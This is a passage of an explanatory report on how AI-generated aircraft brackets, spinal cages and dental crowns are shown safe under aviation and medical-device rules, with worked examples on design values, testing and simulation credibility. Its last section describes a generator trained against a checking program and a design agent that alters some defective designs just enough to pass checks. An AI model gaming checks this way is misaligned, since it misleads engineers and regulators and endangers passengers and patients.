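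| 25.605 | Fabrication | Does the process make sound parts every time? |
| 25.613 | Design values | How strong may the engineer assume the metal is? |

These questions are about the finished structure, its material and its manufacture, so they apply whether a person, an optimiser or a language model chose the shape.

The strength rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations use two levels of load. The limit load is the highest load engineers expect in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The ultimate load is normally 1.5 times as large, and the structure must carry it for at least three seconds without failing. If the bracket's limit load is 500 N, its ultimate load is normally 750 N.

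The earlier check on the bracket compared the stress at 500 N with the yield strength divided by 1.5, which keeps the metal from yielding even at 750 N. The aviation rule, by contrast, lets the bracket bend permanently between 500 and 750 N, provided it doesn't fail. Buckling still counts as failure if it makes the part collapse. The optimised strut in the earlier example was 3 mm square and buckled at 466 N. If it has to carry 750 N at ultimate load, it must be about 3.4 mm square.

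Under *§ 25.307* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant may use structural analysis as proof only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the applicant has to run tests.

An applicant could reasonably argue that FEA solves the same equations for an odd shape as for a plain one, and that a machined aluminium bracket with thick struts will fail in familiar ways. That argument is much weaker for a printed lattice, so two brackets from the same optimiser may need very different amounts of testing.

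The applicant must also cover every critical loading condition. Part 25 prescribes many of these, including gusts, manoeuvres and emergency landings. This gives some protection against a forgotten load case, because the list doesn't depend only on the person who set up the optimiser. Engineers still have to work out how much of each load reaches a particular bracket. The guidance in EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* warns that predictions of some local loads, including those on "any unusual device", are typically unreliable, and that the applicant may have to measure them in flight.

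A part can survive one large load and still crack from fatigue after thousands of small ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.571 Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* covers each part of the structure, such as an engine mounting, that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. The applicant has to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage won't cause such a failure during the aircraft's life.

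In a damage tolerance analysis, engineers assume that a crack exists, calculate how fast it will grow and schedule inspections to find it in time. Suppose a crack in a strut becomes large enough to detect after 12,000 flights and would break the strut after 20,000. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives inspectors at least two chances to find it. If the strut is inside a closed lattice, inspectors may be unable to find the crack. The engineer would then have to show that the part would remain safe if the strut broke, or replace the part long before the crack becomes dangerous.

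Optimisation can make fatigue more important because it removes metal that carries little stress, leaving a larger share of the part under high stress. EASA's *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025) warns that fatigue could become the main risk in parts that engineers have usually designed around a single large load.

Section 25.603 requires that tests or experience establish that the material is suitable and durable, and section 25.605 requires a new fabrication method to have its own test programme. A vendor's description of the plastic, which the Cozy's owner relied on, would not be enough.

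### How many samples make a design value?

Pieces of the same metal vary in strength, so engineers use design values, which they set low enough that nearly all of the material is stronger. If they used the average strength from a few tests, about half of all parts would be weaker than assumed.

How low depends on what happens if the part breaks. Under eCFR's *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, the online text of the US rule, there are two standard levels:

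- If a single member carries the load and its failure would destroy the component's integrity, at least 99% of the material must be stronger than the design value, with 95% confidence. Engineers call this an A-basis value.
- If other members can safely take over the load, 90% is enough, again with 95% confidence. This is a B-basis value.

The simplest way to get a B-basis value is to test 29 samples and use the lowest result. To see why, let x be the strength that exactly 90% of the material exceeds. A design value is safe if it is no higher than x. Each random sample has a 0.9 chance of being stronger than x, so the chance that all n samples are stronger is 0.9ⁿ. Only in that case is the lowest result too high to use. To have 95% confidence, the engineer needs this to happen at most 5% of the time:

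0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

With 28 samples the chance of a value that is too high is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%.

For an A-basis value, x is the strength that 99% of the material exceeds:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 samples. The same arithmetic gave the 299 straight passes in the GKN agent study.

Engineers can use fewer samples if they assume that strengths follow a normal distribution. They then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. For 30 samples, standard tables give a multiple of about 1.78 for B-basis and 3.06 for A-basis. If the average breaking strength is 310 MPa and the standard deviation is 10 MPa, the B-basis value is about 292 MPa and the A-basis value about 279 MPa.

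Calculating an A-basis value from a small number of samples is risky for printed metal. If one part in 200 contains a large pore, 30 samples will probably include none of them, and the calculated value won't reflect the pores. Even a correct A-basis value might not protect against them, because it allows up to 1% of parts to be weaker than the stated value. Inspection and process control have to deal with such flaws.

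Both methods also assume that the samples are independent and represent the parts that will fly. Bars made in one print run share the same powder and machine settings, so testing 29 of them provides little information about how strength varies between runs.

An optimised bracket with five struts counts as redundant only if the other struts can safely carry the load after one fails. An optimiser with a tight limit on material is unlikely to leave spare struts, so the bracket may look redundant and still need the A-basis value.

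Design values affect physical tests too. Suppose a lightened bracket breaks at 800 N, apparently above the 750 N requirement. If the metal in that bracket had a strength of 310 MPa and the design value is 279 MPa, the engineer has to correct the result:

800 × 279/310 = 720 N

The bracket fails, because a weaker copy might break before 750 N. These corrections are required for flight structure with a single load path. The FAA's *AC 25.307-1* (2014) traces the requirement to a 1970 rule change. The simple scaling above works for a strut that snaps but not for one that buckles elastically, because elastic buckling depends on stiffness instead of strength.

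### From test bars to the whole aircraft

Testing 299 complete wings would be impractical, so manufacturers arrange their tests as a pyramid. They start at the bottom with many cheap tests on coupons (small test bars), then test details such as a joint between two struts, then complete parts and assemblies, and sometimes a whole airframe. At each level, engineers compare the results with their analysis before relying on that analysis for the next level up.

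GKN followed this pattern for the printed titanium hinges on an engine access panel, one of the examples in EASA's supplement:

| Level | What GKN tested |
|---|---|
| Coupons | 300 bars from 10 batches, 7 of them made with recycled powder |
| Parts | 10 hinge parts, loaded until they broke |
| Assemblies | Each panel assembly, at ultimate load and at 1.5 times ultimate load |

GKN based the design values on bars printed in the weakest direction, a sensible precaution because printed metal can be weaker across its layers than along them. GKN did no fatigue or vibration tests. The main loads came from people handling the panel on the ground.

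A company can reuse many of the test results from the bottom of the pyramid. If it prints another hinge with the same powder, machine and settings, the coupon results may still apply. But a new shape usually needs new evidence higher up, because coupon tests can't show how a particular joint fails. A generator that produces a new shape every hour therefore adds work mainly at the most expensive levels, unless the company can show that one tested part represents a family of parts.

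Companies increasingly want to replace tests with simulation, according to EASA. The agency expects applicants to show compliance by test, or by analysis supported by test, and considers replacing tests especially challenging for some printed materials. The strength of these materials can depend on the direction of the load, and any of several kinds of damage may cause them to fail. A model that includes only one kind of damage can overestimate the safety margin.

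### How much evidence does a printed part need?

EASA's September 2025 memorandum on printed parts (CM-S-008 Issue 4) adds no new requirements. Parts must meet the existing rules for strength, durability and flammability whatever their material or manufacturing process, but EASA initially expects the effort of showing compliance to be in proportion to the part's criticality, novelty and complexity.

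A part's criticality is how much it matters to safety. The memorandum uses four classes of criticality, based on an ASTM standard. The last column below comes from a draft table for large aeroplanes in EASA's supplement, which is background and not policy.

| Class | What a failure could do | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Directly affect safe flight and landing, or cause serious or fatal injury | Full evidence on materials and strength, plus full fatigue evidence if failure could be catastrophic |
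| B | Indirectly affect safe flight and landing, or cause minor injury | Full evidence on materials and strength, with fatigue still undecided |
| C | Slightly reduce the aircraft's capabilities or slightly increase the crew's workload | Simplified evidence, such as fewer tests |
| D | None of these | Little beyond showing that the part belongs in class D |

So far, the policy covers only classes C and D and gives advice on contacting EASA early. A company that wants to print a class A part still has to meet the normal rules, but it can't use this policy as a ready-made way to meet them.

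A claim that a part has low criticality also needs evidence. An aircraft can fly without an access panel, but GKN's panels were on engines mounted on the fuselage, ahead of a high tail, so its safety assessment had to consider whether a loose panel could hit something or jam a system. GKN also designed the panel so that more than one attachment must fail before it comes off. An assessment of a generated bracket should likewise consider where the pieces would go if it broke, even if it holds only a reading light.

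Even a low-criticality part can need a lot of work at first if its material or process is new. EASA expects more development work for the first use of a new printed material or process than for a similar conventional part. This helps explain why GKN tested 300 coupons for a few hinges.

Other companies limited the consequences of failure by keeping conventional parts alongside the printed ones. Lufthansa Technik printed links that hold an anti-icing ring inside an engine inlet. EASA reports that at most four of the nine links may be printed until the company has shown that printed links don't cause unusual wear. Technicians regularly check the first printed links with a borescope, a camera on a thin probe. Liebherr printed one of the three sensor brackets on the Airbus A350's nose landing gear and machined the other two.

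The GKN, Lufthansa Technik and Liebherr parts were certified or close to it when EASA published them as examples. They are good evidence that printed metal can meet aviation rules, but EASA doesn't describe them as AI-designed. In all three cases, the manufacturing approval covers only one printer, identified by its serial number. Printing the same file on another printer, even one of the same model, would need further approval.

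In the supplement, EASA calls for particular attention to "mathematically optimised structures which rely on internal non-visible or uninspectible features", which include many generated shapes. An internal lattice may save weight, but its surfaces stay rough because no tool can reach them, and rough surfaces tend to crack sooner. An engineer can avoid much of this problem by constraining the optimiser to leave openings for inspection or avoid closed cavities, though this adds some weight.

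The FAA published guidance for printed engine parts, AC 33.15-3, in 2023. It covers powder bed fusion, which melts thin layers of metal powder. As an advisory circular, it describes an acceptable approach and doesn't create a new rule. NASA's standard for printed spaceflight hardware, NASA-STD-6030, also classifies parts by the consequences of failure, then by how heavily loaded they are and how difficult they are to build and inspect. An optimised lattice could be heavily loaded and difficult to build and inspect even if its failure would be harmless. Neither document approves a part's shape or applies to a generated bracket milled from solid metal.

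### Do regulators' AI documents cover design tools?

Engineers can analyse and test an AI-designed part without knowing how the software chose its shape, because the shape is fixed before anyone makes the part. By contrast, a trained model that helps to land an aircraft has to deal with new situations on every flight, so the regulator needs evidence about the model itself.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and EASA's concept papers on machine learning mainly cover AI that performs a task in aviation, such as assisting a pilot or an air traffic controller. They don't replace the structural rules for a bracket. It is less clear how far their principles apply to AI that an engineer uses in the office, so an applicant who wants to use such a tool's output as evidence should ask the regulator first.

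If a language model proposes a bracket and engineers check it with established software and a test, the model's reliability hardly matters. But if a surrogate model predicts that the bracket will survive 750 N and the applicant offers that prediction as proof, the prediction becomes a structural analysis under section 25.307. The applicant would then have to show that experience supports the method for this kind of structure. That would be difficult for an unusual shape, so it is usually easier to use the surrogate to search for a design and conventional analysis to prove that it is strong enough.

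*BWB and AI*, an article by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, lists uses of AI that the FAA would supposedly accept or reject. The AI assistant Copilot produced part of that material by summarising public documents, so the list isn't reliable evidence of FAA policy.

In June 2026, the FAA proposed its own changes to Part 25, which it says are meant to reduce the number of exemptions, special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. A special condition is an extra requirement for a feature that the existing rules don't properly cover. A finding of equivalent safety lets a design depart from the wording of a rule if other features make it just as safe. Each one takes time to negotiate, so the FAA wants to write the common ones into the rules.

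The proposal would also bring some US rules closer to Europe's. Shepardson (2026) says in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* that this could benefit manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists changes in areas including cabin interiors, emergency exits, toilet fire protection and the controls for propellers and reverse thrust. It lists no relaxation of the strength or fatigue rules and no special treatment for AI-designed parts, so the proposal seems unlikely to reduce the testing that a generated bracket needs. The changes were still only proposed when the FAA extended the public comment period in August.

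### How far have AI-designed parts got?

In 2015, Airbus and the software company Autodesk presented one of the best-known examples, a partition for the A320 that separates the cabin from the galley and supports a folding seat for a flight attendant. An algorithm designed it as a web of thin struts about 45% lighter than the existing partition. It was too big to print in one piece, so the companies assembled it from more than 100 printed metal parts.

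The seat makes this partition harder to approve than its place in the cabin suggests. Part 25 includes a crash test for seats in which the forward deceleration reaches at least 16 g. For a 77 kg attendant, that corresponds to a force of roughly:

77 × 16 × 9.81 ≈ 12,000 N

The partition has to withstand its share of this force without injuring the attendant or blocking the way out. Because a failure could hurt someone, the partition wouldn't belong in class C or D, the only classes that EASA's policy on printed parts covers. The EASA supplement notes that no established strategy yet exists for showing that printed parts meet the rules on crash loads.

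The partition had gone beyond a computer study to a prototype, but it had not yet been certified. Airbus planned a 16 g test as part of certification for possible use on the A320.

NASA's generated structures have gone further towards real use. The Goddard team that turns mission requirements into machined metal components has designed parts for instruments and spacecraft, including a titanium support for EXCITE, a telescope that flies under a balloon. These parts don't need a civil type certificate, and NASA decides whether to accept them through its own project reviews and tests.

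This is useful evidence that experienced engineers will accept generated shapes for demanding work, but it is weaker evidence about airliners. A space instrument is usually a single item that gets individual attention, and its heaviest loads often come during a launch that takes minutes. An airliner bracket may be installed in hundreds of aircraft and have to last tens of thousands of flights in each, with ordinary maintenance.

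JetZero is using AI at a much earlier stage. The US company is developing a blended wing body, an aircraft whose wide fuselage merges into its wings. Changing the wing therefore changes the fuselage, and engineers normally spend a long time updating the geometry by hand. With the software company nTop and the chip designer Nvidia, JetZero demonstrated AI agents that change the design's parameters, rebuild the shape and send it to aerodynamic analysis.

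nTop says one engineer can set up dozens of versions for the agents to analyse overnight. JetZero's chief executive, Tom O'Leary, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, "We're running a million conceptual designs". The agents follow rules from Norm Princen, a former chief engineer for Boeing's blended wing body programmes.

These studies are for the airliner and military tanker that JetZero hopes to build later. The company had already frozen the design of its first demonstrator aircraft. Engineers can use nTop's software up to the preliminary design review, then work out the details in conventional tools. The brackets, joints and skins whose strength JetZero must prove under Part 25 therefore come later, and few of the million concepts will need a certification plan.

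## What must be shown before an AI-designed medical device can be used?

A spinal fusion cage is a small hollow implant that a surgeon puts between two vertebrae in place of a worn disc. It holds the vertebrae apart while bone grows through it and joins them. Manufacturers 3D-print many cages in titanium with a porous lattice, a kind of shape that topology optimisation produces well.

Like the aircraft bracket, a generated cage needs evidence about its strength, material and manufacture. Device regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also expect a record of how the company got from the patient's needs to the finished design.

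The rules depend on what the AI does. If an optimiser proposes a lattice for a titanium device and engineers then finalise the shape and test it, the titanium part is the medical device and the AI is only a design tool. If a company sells software that designs a dental crown from each patient's scan, the software can also be a medical device that needs its own review. As in aviation, a trained model inside the product, such as one that chooses doses in a drug pump, needs its own evidence.

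### Design controls

Design controls are the steps that a company must take and record while it develops a device:

| Step | What it means | Example for the cage |
|---|---|---|
| User need | What patients and surgeons need | An implant that keeps the vertebrae apart until they fuse |
| Design input | A measurable requirement | Survive 5 million cycles of a stated compressive load |
| Design output | A full description of what to make | Geometry file, titanium specification, printing and cleaning instructions |
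| Verification | Showing that the outputs meet the inputs | Fatigue tests on printed cages |
| Validation | Showing that the device meets the need in its intended use | Trials in which surgeons insert production cages with the real instruments |

The company also reviews the design at planned stages, transfers it to production and assesses every later change. It keeps the plans, results and decisions in a design and development file, known under the old US rule as a design history file.

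A generator turns inputs into outputs, and its settings can't replace the inputs. Suppose the engineers give an optimiser six load cases and a limit on material, but nobody mentions that the surgeon has to grip the cage with an insertion tool. The cage can pass every verification test and still have nowhere for the tool to grip. Validation should catch this, but by then the company may have to repeat the fatigue tests on a new shape.

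Keeping the exact geometry file, the generator's version and its settings is also worthwhile, because running the generator again may produce a different lattice. Tests on the first lattice wouldn't automatically apply to the second.

### Managing risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the hazards, works out how each could injure someone, reduces the risks and judges whether those that remain are acceptable. It continues this work after the device goes on sale, using complaints and reports of failures.

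For example, a lattice can trap loose titanium powder from the printer, and the powder might later escape and irritate the patient's tissue. The best remedy is a safer design, with channels wide enough to clean. The next best is protection during manufacture, such as a cleaning process and checks for leftover powder. A warning in the instructions comes last, and it would do little good here because the surgeon can't see inside the lattice.

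If the company chooses wider channels, the minimum width becomes a new design input. The engineers then have to add it to the optimiser's constraints and measure it in the printed cage.

### The US quality rule of 2026

A new US rule for device companies took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the industry's international standard for quality management. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, the old and new requirements are substantially similar overall. The design controls are now in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, which the FDA listed in a 2026 clearance letter among the requirements for the device it cleared.

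During inspections, the FDA can now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. Inspectors may also review records from before February 2026. An ISO 13485 certificate doesn't exempt a company from inspection. A revised edition of the standard won't become US law unless the FDA amends its rule.

ISO 13485 also covers software that a company uses in its quality system, in production or for measurement. The company must validate the software for that use before relying on it, and again after changes where appropriate. The effort must match the risk. The 2016 edition has no separate requirements for AI.

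A generator that only proposes shapes should therefore need modest evidence if engineers check every shape independently. A program that decides whether a cage has passed, or sends files straight to the printer, needs much more evidence because people may not catch its mistakes. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a design tool, the company should find out whether its earlier validation still applies. Even a validated tool can produce a bad cage, so validating the tool doesn't replace verifying the design.

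### Clearance, approval and the European route

Most moderate-risk (Class II) devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or make the new device less safe or effective. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. The FDA cleared the ORIO-3D Cage System this way in April 2026, as a Class II device (FDA, 2026).

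Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves. The company has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate can use a third route, called De Novo.

A generated shape doesn't automatically mean that a cage needs premarket approval. But clearance is based on a comparison with an existing device, so it doesn't show that an optimised cage helps patients more than an ordinary one. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA records, describes the evidence for one printed titanium lattice cage. Laboratory tests applied steady and repeated loads in compression and shear, measured the cage's resistance to subsidence (sinking into the bone) and checked the metal. The evidence included no clinical data. Innolitics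 says the manufacturer used a worst-case analysis to choose which version to test.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. A manufacturer has to:

- classify the device by risk and show that it meets the general safety and performance requirements
- run quality and risk management systems
- evaluate the clinical evidence
- keep technical documentation and monitor the device after sale

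An independent organisation called a notified body must also assess the manufacturer's work on all but the lowest-risk devices before they can carry the CE mark, which allows their sale across the EU. A spinal cage is normally in class III in the EU, the highest-risk class, but in Class II in the US, so it may need more clinical evidence in Europe.

Some devices certified under the older EU rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, but a newly designed cage must meet the current regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying that regulation, so manufacturers should check for amendments.

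### What makes a simulation credible enough?

Much of the evidence for a generated implant may come from simulation. The ASME V&V 40 standard, published in 2018, sets out how to decide how much support a simulation needs. The FDA built on it in guidance issued in November 2023. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on that guidance, describes nine steps:

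1. State the question of interest. "Is the cage safe?" is too broad. "Will every size survive 5 million cycles of the stated load?" is specific enough to answer.
2. State the context of use, meaning what the simulation will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
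4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect, such as software tests and comparisons with a bench test.
5. Set credibility goals. For the number of test samples, for instance, the options might be one, several or enough for statistical analysis.
6. Explain why the planned evidence would be sufficient. This is a good time to ask the FDA for feedback.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results are sufficient, including any goals that the model missed.
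9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results.

In the third step, the engineer asks how likely and how severe the harm to a patient could be if the company got the question wrong. This consequence doesn't depend on how good the model is. A broken cage might mean another operation, even if someone built the simulation carefully. The model's influence is high if the simulation is the only evidence, and lower if there is also evidence from a physical test.

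Whatever the risk, the FDA recommends some evidence that the code is correct, some about numerical error (mesh convergence, for example) and some that the model can reproduce real-world data. If engineers tuned the model to match a test, that match can count as some evidence for the model, but usually only alongside independent validation. Neither the standard nor the guidance provides a formula for overall credibility, so the company has to justify its choices.

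The FDA's guidance covers physics-based models but not stand-alone machine learning, so it isn't enough by itself for a surrogate model trained on finite element analysis (FEA) results. For hybrid models, the FDA suggests separating the physics from the machine learning as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics, and asking the agency early about the machine learning.

### Choosing which cage to test

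Suppose a company makes a generated lattice cage in 12 sizes. At five cycles a second, one fatigue test of 5 million cycles takes 11.6 days. Testing six cages of every size would take one machine 833 days, while testing six cages of one size would take 69 days. The company therefore uses FEA to find the worst-case size, the one most likely to break, and tests only that size.

The worst case isn't always the smallest or largest size. A wider cage has more struts to share the load, but a taller one may bend more easily. If the generator creates a new lattice for each size, a middle size may have one badly supported strut. Simulating all 12 sizes is safest.

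Here are made-up results for the four sizes with the highest stress:

| Size | Predicted peak stress (MPa) | Possible true stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, tall | 452 | 438–485 |
| Wide, tall | 440 | 427–472 |
| Medium, tall | 400 | 388–429 |
| Narrow, short | 380 | 369–408 |

The ranges use errors that ASTM reports in its standard for simulating a tibial tray, the metal plate that sits on the shinbone in a knee replacement. The FEA stress was 6.8% below the strain-gauge measurement at one point and 3.1% above it at another. If the FEA stress of 452 for the narrow, tall cage is off by the same percentages, the true stress could be between 452/1.031 and 452/0.932.

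The first two ranges overlap, so the company should test both sizes. It can skip the other two, because even their highest possible stresses are below the narrow, tall cage's lowest. These limits are optimistic for a lattice, though, because they come from two points on a tray in one laboratory, and printed struts can differ from the design. But an error that affects every size equally wouldn't change the ranking.

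The engineers also have to repeat the analysis for shear, because the size that is weakest in compression may not be weakest when the load pushes sideways. ASME's VVUQ 40.1 (2026) gives a full worked example of this kind of choice for a tibial tray. FDA's *Additively Manufactured Mock Spine Cage Designs for Mechanical Performance Test Assessments* provides 16 printable cages with three lattice types, which laboratories can use to practise the physical test.

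### If the simulation replaces the test

Now suppose the company wants to skip the fatigue test altogether. The question of interest and the harm from a wrong answer stay the same, but the simulation has to do much more:

| | Simulation chooses the size to test | Simulation replaces the test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must predict | Which size has the highest stress | Whether every size survives 5 million cycles |
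| Other evidence | Fatigue tests on the chosen size | None for these cages |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
| Useful validation | Strain or stiffness measurements on several sizes | Fatigue tests on similar printed lattices, with uncertainty included |

If the model underestimates the stress by 30% in every size, the first approach still selects the right cage to test, and the fatigue test can reveal that it is too weak. With the second approach, nothing would reveal the error before patients received the cage.

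Fatigue also magnifies small errors. Over a limited range, engineers often describe the number of cycles to failure, N, with the formula:

N = Cσ⁻ᵐ

Here σ is the stress, and C and m come from tests on the material. If m is 10 and the predicted stress is 6.8% too low, the true life is only 0.932¹⁰, or about 49%, of the predicted life. A cage predicted to last 8 million cycles would break after about 4 million and fail the requirement. An error that hardly matters for ranking the sizes can therefore make a failing cage appear to pass when the simulation is the only evidence.

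*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to both kinds of use. Park and Lee modelled a titanium plate for broken ribs and compared the model with bending tests on four real plates.

| Use of the model | Other evidence | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Show that plates with 10 or 12 holes perform as well as the 8-hole plate | None | 5%, with uncertainty included |
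| Predict how pre-bent 8-hole plates perform | Tests on ten pre-bent plates | 10% |

The model's errors for the original plate ranged from 2.2% to 4.7%, which met the stricter limit for relying on simulation alone. Errors for the pre-bent plates reached about 7%, which was acceptable only alongside physical tests.

The stricter use also required a comparison between the model's error E and the uncertainty in the inputs and measurements:

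|E| ≤ 1.73 √(u_input² + u_test²)

For the force needed to bend the plate by 10 mm, the error was 6.8 N and the right-hand side was 3.0 N, so the model failed this check even though it passed the 5% limit. Park and Lee attribute the difference to their simplified treatment of metal that has started to bend permanently. The two checks are useful together because a careless experiment has a large uncertainty, which would make the second check easier to pass.

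The 5% result is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the agreement comes from calibration. Park and Lee chose the friction between the plate and the rollers partly because it gave the best match with the tests. With half as much friction, the force at 10 mm would have been 9% too low.

The model predicted that adding holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. This is expected because the standard test bends only the region between the rollers, and the extra holes only make the plate longer. The prediction is little evidence of how a longer plate would behave on a moving ribcage. Park and Lee conclude that someone would have to test the longer plates before the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence for a regulator.

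### A cage optimised for one patient

A generator can also design a separate cage for each patient. *In silico medical device testing* (Smit, Aage and colleagues, 2024) reports designs for seven patients, based on their CT scans. Topology optimisation maximised the stiffness of the cage and surrounding bone under six load cases, while limiting strain in the bone. Each design took 24 hours on 1,000 processor cores.

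The researchers then simulated a severe load in different software. They divided the strain in each piece of bone by a limit of 1.5% in tension or 2% in compression and took the highest ratio as a measure of subsidence risk. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts overloaded bone. The optimised cages reduced the median ratio by 89% in titanium and 94% in the plastic PEEK, compared with an off-the-shelf cage.

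For a patient with a bone density of 0.25 g/cm³, the fitted results give a ratio of 14.8 for the off-the-shelf cage, 3.8 for a cage that matches only the shape of the bone and 2.0 for the optimised cage. These are large improvements, but they don't mean that the bone was safe. The test scored bone strain, which the optimiser was also set to limit, so nobody yet knows how well the ratio predicts subsidence in real patients.

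Smit and colleagues rated the model's influence as medium because a surgeon would also use other information. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as low because, in their worst case, the patient would receive an off-the-shelf cage, the current standard treatment. But the model could also wrongly favour the optimised cage, and the patient would then receive a new and possibly worse implant. A regulator might therefore reasonably rate the consequence higher.

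A higher rating would require better evidence than the study has. In one patient with weak bone, changing the load by 2.5% changed the risk ratio by up to 17.9%, and using a different material model for the bone changed it by 108%. The earlier physical tests of the cages didn't include bone. The researchers judged the model credible enough for its stated use, but they expect a regulatory submission to need more verification and validation.

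### Clearing a range of designs

A full 510(k) review for every patient's cage would be impractical. The FDA's 2017 guidance on additive manufacturing offers an alternative for patient-matched devices, which a company adapts to each patient within limits the FDA calls "a specified design envelope". The company validates the envelope and shows that the worst cases within it are substantially equivalent to a predicate device. It can then make any design within the envelope without a new submission.

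The guidance also covers printing, the removal of leftover material and mechanical testing. It recommends that the design software stop users from exceeding the cleared limits. The age of the scan also matters, because even a perfectly made implant may not fit if the patient's anatomy has changed since the scan.

For a cage, the envelope might allow heights from 8 to 14 mm, angles from 0 to 12°, porosity from 50% to 65% and struts at least 0.6 mm thick. An envelope works well if every cage uses the same lattice pattern, because engineers can search the allowed combinations for the weakest. It is much less reliable if the optimiser can arrange the struts freely, because two cages can have the same height, angle, porosity and minimum thickness while most of the struts in one lie sideways to the load.

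The company could solve this by fixing the lattice pattern and letting the optimiser change only the strut thickness. It could instead simulate every patient's cage and reject any with higher stress than the one that passed the fatigue test. That gives the optimiser more freedom, but the model's influence rises because nobody can fatigue-test a cage and then implant it.

A patient-matched device isn't the same as a custom one. The US exemption for custom devices covers at most five units a year of a device type, for conditions too rare to study in clinical trials. EU law defines a custom-made device as one made for a particular patient from a written prescription that specifies its design characteristics. Such a device carries no CE mark, but its manufacturer must document the design, declare that the device meets the safety requirements, and explain any exceptions. Since May 2026, when a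 transition period ended, makers of class III custom-made implants have also needed a certificate from a notified body.

The EU definition of a custom-made device excludes devices that a manufacturer mass-produces by industrial processes, even if a doctor prescribes each one. A company that uses AI to design implants from thousands of scans, all within one validated range, would therefore normally need CE marking for them.

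### Dental crowns that AI proposes

Dentistry already uses AI to propose the shape of individual devices. AccessGUDID's *Dentbird Crown*, an entry in the US device database, describes Imagoworks software that works from a 3D scan of a patient's mouth. Neural networks and conventional CAD software identify the tooth, propose the margin line where the crown will meet it, and produce an initial design. The user can change the design before exporting it for manufacture. According to AccessGUDID, version 3 designed only crowns, while version 4 also designs bridges and fillings made outside the mouth.

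The database entry shows that the product is on sale, but it isn't a test report. Innolitics (2024) summarises the evidence behind the clearance that the company Ray received in May 2024 for a similar type of software. Trained dentists use Ray's software to design crowns, bridges and orthodontic appliances. Ray tested the software, its hardware and how they worked together, but submitted no clinical data. These tests are evidence that the software works as specified, but they don't show how often an AI's first proposal would fit a patient.

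A better test of that would use scans the developer had never seen. Dentists could mark the correct margin lines, and a laboratory could make some of the crowns and measure the gaps. The largest gap matters more than the average, because bacteria can get in at a single wide point. Dentists often treat about 0.12 mm as the limit, and a crown with an average gap of 0.05 mm can still have a 0.3 mm gap in one place. The test would also count how often dentists changed the proposed design and how often they missed a fault.

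With both products, a trained user is responsible for reviewing the design. Before cementing the finished crown, the dentist can also try it in the patient's mouth, check the margin and bite, and send it back if necessary. An occasional bad proposal is therefore much less dangerous than it would be for a spinal cage, because a surgeon can't check the cage's fatigue strength during the operation.

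## Can checking keep pace with generated designs, and who answers for the result?

A dentist can check every proposed crown because patients arrive one at a time, but a generator can produce a thousand brackets overnight. Nobody has time to study them all, so a company would sort them with software first.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 brackets are defective. The checking software catches 95% of defective designs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones:

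| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Defective | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The software reduces the share of defective designs from 10% to about 0.6% and leaves 140 designs for people to check. If an engineer needs two hours for each, that is 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

A company that needs only one good bracket can throw away all 140 flagged designs. It loses 45 good designs that cost almost nothing to generate, and its engineers can spend their time on the best few that passed. This doesn't work if each design is for a different patient or a different place on an aircraft, because the company then has to repair or replace every flagged design.

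Better generators shorten the queue less than one might expect. If only 1% of the 1,000 designs were defective, the same software would still flag about 59, about 50 of them false alarms.

### When the generator is optimised against the checker

The 95% catch rate depends on the kinds of defect in the designs as well as on the software. Suppose 95 of the defective brackets have walls that are too thin, and the other five would break under a sideways load that nobody listed. The software catches all 95 thin walls and misses the other five defects. If developers train the generator to pass the software's checks, the generator will stop making thin walls. Only defects that the software can't detect will remain, so its catch rate will fall to zero even though its code hasn't changed.

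The number of undetected defects can also rise. An optimiser that minimises weight removes material wherever the checks allow it. The number of brackets with a sideways weakness could therefore rise from five to several hundred, and the software would pass nearly all of them.

An agent that revises flagged designs creates a similar risk. Suppose it repairs 70% of the 95 defective brackets and changes the other 30% just enough to pass, leaving them defective. If the 45 good brackets that were flagged also pass, the company has 1,000 approved designs, of which about 33 are defective. That is 3.3%, almost six times the 0.6% among the designs that passed the first time. Discarding the flagged brackets and generating new ones in the same way would be safer. About 0.6% of the designs that pass would still be defective, because the software's results would not influence the new designs.

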